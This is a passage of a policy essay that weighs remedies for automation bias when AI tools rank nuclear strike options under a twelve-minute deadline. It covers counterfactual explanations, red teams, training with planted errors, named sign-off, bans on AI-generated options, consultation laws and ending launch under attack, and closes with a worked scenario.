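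Explanations are the most popular remedy for opaque software, but the evidence that they would help here is weak. The pathologists' program gave a simple kind of explanation by marking the cells it had counted, yet its mistakes still led experts to abandon correct judgements. A language model's explanation might be fluent but unreliable, and the leader might need a minute or two to listen to it.

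A better explanation would state what would have to be different for another option to come first. In the earlier scoring example, with a penalty of five points for every million deaths, A scored 48.5 and B scored 60. Since B destroys 70% of the weapons, its score falls to A's when:

70 − 5 × (deaths in millions) = 48.5

The president could hear in one sentence that B comes first unless it would kill more than about 4.3 million people. If the true figure is five million, B would score only 45 and A would come first. She wouldn't learn about the missing city from that sentence, but she would know to question the estimate of deaths from B.

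The same method also reveals the hidden value judgement. With the original estimates, B comes first only if the penalty for a million deaths is between about 0.7 and 11.8 points. A president could decide in peacetime whether she agrees with that range. The method works only for a program with an explicit formula, which is a reason to prefer such programs to language models for any ranking.

### Changing what the staff do

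Other remedies apply to the people who handle the options before the president does. A separate team could argue against the top option. Unlike the busy co-pilots in Skitka's study, it would have no other work. It would still need its own data, as the officers had during the false alarms of 1980. For options written in advance, the team could finish its work years before a crisis. On the call, it might need a minute to state its strongest objection.

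However, a president may learn to ignore people whose job is to object. In the European Leadership Network's workshop, groups tended to set aside output that contradicted them. The team could also do harm if the top recommendation were to wait, because it would then have to argue for a strike. It would be better to have the team look for the most serious mistake in the assessment, whether that mistake favours striking or waiting.

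Training with planted errors has the strongest experimental support of the three staff remedies. In the life-support experiment and the student thesis on nuclear crises, people followed wrong advice much less often once they had seen the aid fail. Explaining automation bias to the students in Skitka's study helped only partly.

An exercise could include planted errors, such as the program leaving out a city or classifying a satellite launch as a missile attack. These exercises would take no time in a real crisis, but they would take hours beforehand from a president and advisers who have had little exposure to the process. A president who had seen several staged failures might distrust the program too much and dismiss a real attack, so the exercises would need to include cases where the program is right and the people are wrong. The errors would also have to vary, or participants would learn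 to look for the ones they saw the year before.

Named sign-off would require a specific person to confirm a specific check. For example, the file would have to state which analyst compared the casualty estimate for option B with a current map, and when, rather than just "Approved by the planning staff". The earlier experiments on accountability suggest that this works only if the analyst feels accountable. A narrow task is more likely to produce that feeling than a signature on a whole plan, though nobody has shown this for nuclear planning.

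Sign-off adds no time to the call if officials do it in advance, but perhaps several minutes if staff revise an option during the crisis. People could easily fall into the habit of signing without checking. Sign-off could also make the analyst easy to blame when the real fault was old data or too little time. The file should therefore mark which figures are unchecked, so that an analyst who runs out of time has no reason to pretend to have checked them.

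### Barring AI from the option menu

A larger change would prohibit AI from generating or ranking nuclear options. Software could still process sensor data and check arithmetic, but people would write the list of options. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* supports caution, quoting the view that language models are too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis in nuclear decisions. Kimball fears that lists made by algorithms would leave out creative, human solutions.

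Human planners have also neglected these procedures. The American war plan of 1960 gave the president almost no choice, and the Nuclear Biscuit simulation offered strikes but no option to wait. Banning AI from preparing the options would remove the machine's mistakes but not the president's tendency to accept advice, since people in the experiments followed human advisers about as readily as machines.

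Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, makes the opposing case in New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*. A president facing an attack has only minutes, and an AI tool might help him compare tailored options, including their harm to civilians, more carefully than he can today. Ford concedes that the decision might still be worse than one made over hours or days with a large staff, but the president would have neither the time nor the staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also describes benefits in planning but maintains that critical decisions require human judgement.

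The ban could also weaken deterrence. An adversary might move its missiles after American planners had picked their targets, hoping to leave the president with an outdated list. It would have less reason to expect this to work if AI could quickly revise the list. A ban would give up this advantage, and the United States could hardly verify that Russia or China had done the same, because software is easy to hide.

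The argument is weaker than it appears, because submarines on patrol could do terrible damage with plans that people wrote months earlier. An adversary would have to be reckless to attack because it expected the leader's retaliatory options to be badly ranked. The boundary of the ban is a more serious problem. The Pentagon plans to connect nuclear and conventional command systems, according to the Arms Control Association. A nuclear planner could then easily use an estimate or a target list that AI produced for a conventional operation.

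A narrower ban might be easier to defend. Planners could use AI in peacetime, when they have days to check its work, but no program could add, remove or rerank nuclear options after an attack warning. This would prevent a new, smaller strike option from appearing halfway through the president's deliberation. In the surveys about Iran, that sequence increased support for nuclear use. Ford's objection applies directly to this version because he thinks AI would help most in the minutes after a warning. The disagreement is over whether a new option that nobody has had time to check is likely to be better than an older one that people have checked.

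Kimball also proposes automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation, but these wouldn't stop a president from accepting an AI's ranking of the options.

### Requiring consultation before first use

A law could require the president to consult other officials, or get their agreement, before ordering first use, which means using nuclear weapons before an adversary has done so. An official whose agreement is required can stop her, but if she only has to consult, she can order the strike even after hearing that the casualty figure looks wrong.

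Consultation suits crises in which the president raises the option of a nuclear strike with the military, rather than being alerted by it, because there is usually time to bring in people who have not already accepted the plan. An hour's delay may do little harm in a war that has lasted for weeks. But the experiments with pairs and crews give no reason to expect much from extra people who read the same briefing. The law would help more if it brought in someone with separate information, such as a diplomat in contact with the adversary or an intelligence official who had not used the program.

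Attack warnings complicate such a law. A president who believes missiles are on their way will not think of her response as first use, but if the alarm is false, it will be the first nuclear strike of the war. A law that applied until a nuclear weapon had exploded would close this gap, but the president would then have to reach the other officials within the twelve minutes. Blair describes exercises that none of the key advisers joined, which suggests that she could fail to reach them.

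Defenders of sole authority argue that consultation weakens deterrence. Under extended deterrence, the United States has promised to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. An adversary that invaded an ally with conventional forces might expect American officials to still be debating a nuclear response when the war ended. Allies who shared that expectation might want their own nuclear weapons. In the statement France delivered at the United Nations, the three Western nuclear powers said extended deterrence had helped prevent the spread of nuclear weapons for decades.

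This problem is more serious with a veto than with a duty to consult, because an adversary could try to influence or kill the person who holds the veto. A duty to consult leaves the president free to act, and the delay it adds matters little in a slow war. Kimball would go further and have nuclear states agree that their weapons' sole purpose is to deter nuclear attack. That would rule out nuclear use against a conventional invasion, so the objection about allies applies more strongly to this proposal.

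### Ending reliance on launch under attack

The last change would give the president time by removing the need to fire silo-based missiles before they are destroyed. Under American policy, presidents already need not rely on launch under attack. Ending reliance in practice would mean changing the plans, exercises and briefings so that nobody would start a countdown to the silos' destruction. Kimball calls for moving away from postures that depend on prompt retaliation. India has long urged states to take weapons off high alert, according to News India Times.

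Several of the other proposals take up some of the president's time to decide, but this one would extend it. The experiments do not clearly show that time pressure makes people trust a machine more, so the reform might not reduce automation bias itself. It would, however, let the president use evidence that does not exist in the first minutes, such as whether radars confirm the attack and, eventually, whether warheads land. If none landed, the president would know there was no attack to retaliate for, whatever the AI had advised.

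Chambers and colleagues give the deterrence case for keeping the option to launch before enemy missiles arrive. An enemy planning a disarming strike cannot be sure of destroying American missiles that might be launched before its own arrive. If it knew that the president would wait, it could count on destroying many of them, and it might also hope to kill the president or cut communications before anyone could order a response. A president who waited might then lose the chance to destroy the weapons the enemy had kept back for further strikes.

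Launching early would not stop the missiles already in flight, and submarines could still retaliate after the attack. Before giving up the option to launch early, governments would therefore need confidence that their submarines could survive and that the command system could reach them after the president's death. This change would also not help a president who was considering nuclear use in a long war, where the difficulty is not a short deadline.

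### The twelve-minute case again

The most promising procedures for the call itself are recording a first judgement and always listing waiting as an option. Both take little time. The first has moderate support from the flight-planning experiment, and the second has moderate support from a survey about nuclear choices. They would help in different ways in the invented case, where the program leaves out a city and wrongly ranks option B first.

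Under the first procedure, the president joins with twelve minutes left. An officer tells her that satellites have detected an attack but no radar has confirmed it. Before any strike options appear, he asks what she wants to achieve, what evidence she needs and how many deaths she would accept. She says she wants to prevent further attacks, wants to know what the radars show, and will not kill millions of people if a smaller strike would be enough. About ten and a half minutes remain.

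The screen then shows B ranked first, with two million deaths, and A second, with 300,000. The ranking conflicts with what she has just said, so she asks why B is better. The general replies that it destroys 70% of the adversary's weapons instead of 50%. She doesn't think the difference is worth 1.7 million lives and decides to use A if the attack proves real. Nobody has found the missing city, but the error no longer affects her decision because she has rejected B.

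If a different president had answered that she wanted to destroy as many weapons as possible, the ranking would have looked reasonable and she would have had less reason to question it. The procedure makes the choice more her own, but it does not ensure that she will notice a wrong number.

Under the second procedure, the ranking appears at once, but waiting for the radars is one of the options. On Blair's timetable, the radars report between 10 and 15 minutes after the adversary's launch. The president joined the call after about five and a half minutes, so the radar report would reach her between four and a half and nine and a half minutes into it. Even the latest report would leave her two and a half minutes to launch the land-based missiles. The invented screen left out this option, although waiting would only have reduced her time to deliberate.

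She chooses to wait. If the alarm is false and the radars find nothing, she orders no strike, and neither the ranking nor the missing city does any harm. If the attack is real and the confirmation comes late, she has two and a half minutes to choose among three strikes, one of which is listed with the wrong death toll. She may well take B because it is at the top. To avoid this, she would have to use the wait to question the options, for instance by asking who had compared the casualty figures with a map.

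She could also let the twelve minutes run out. In a real attack, she would probably lose the missiles in their silos. The submarines would remain, and an analyst might have hours to find the missing city before she had to decide whether to use them.
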